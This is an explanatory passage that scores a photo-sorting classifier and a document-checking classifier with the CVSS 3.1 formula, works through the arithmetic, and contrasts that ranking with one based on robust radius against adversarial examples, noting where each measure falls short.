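CVSS 3.1 is an older version of the system with a simple formula. For flaws whose effects stay within one system, it adds a score for ease of attack to a score for harm, then rounds up to one decimal place. The ease score is 8.22 times the weights for position, complexity, access rights and the involvement of another person. Rating the harm as low for the photo sorter and high for the document checker gives

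photo sorter: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 + 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 2.46

document checker: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 7.48

The company should fix the document checker before the photo sorter, because anyone can reach the document checker and a successful attack on it does more harm. Ranking the two by robust radius would put the photo sorter first, because its radius is ten times smaller.

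CVSS is also incomplete. Its designers built it for specific software flaws, whereas nearly every classifier has adversarial examples, and its base score measures severity, not the likelihood of an attack. The robust radius is more useful when the company is choosing between two versions of the document checker with the same accuracy, access and consequences. The version with the larger radius is then the better choice, provided that the norm matches the changes a forger would make.
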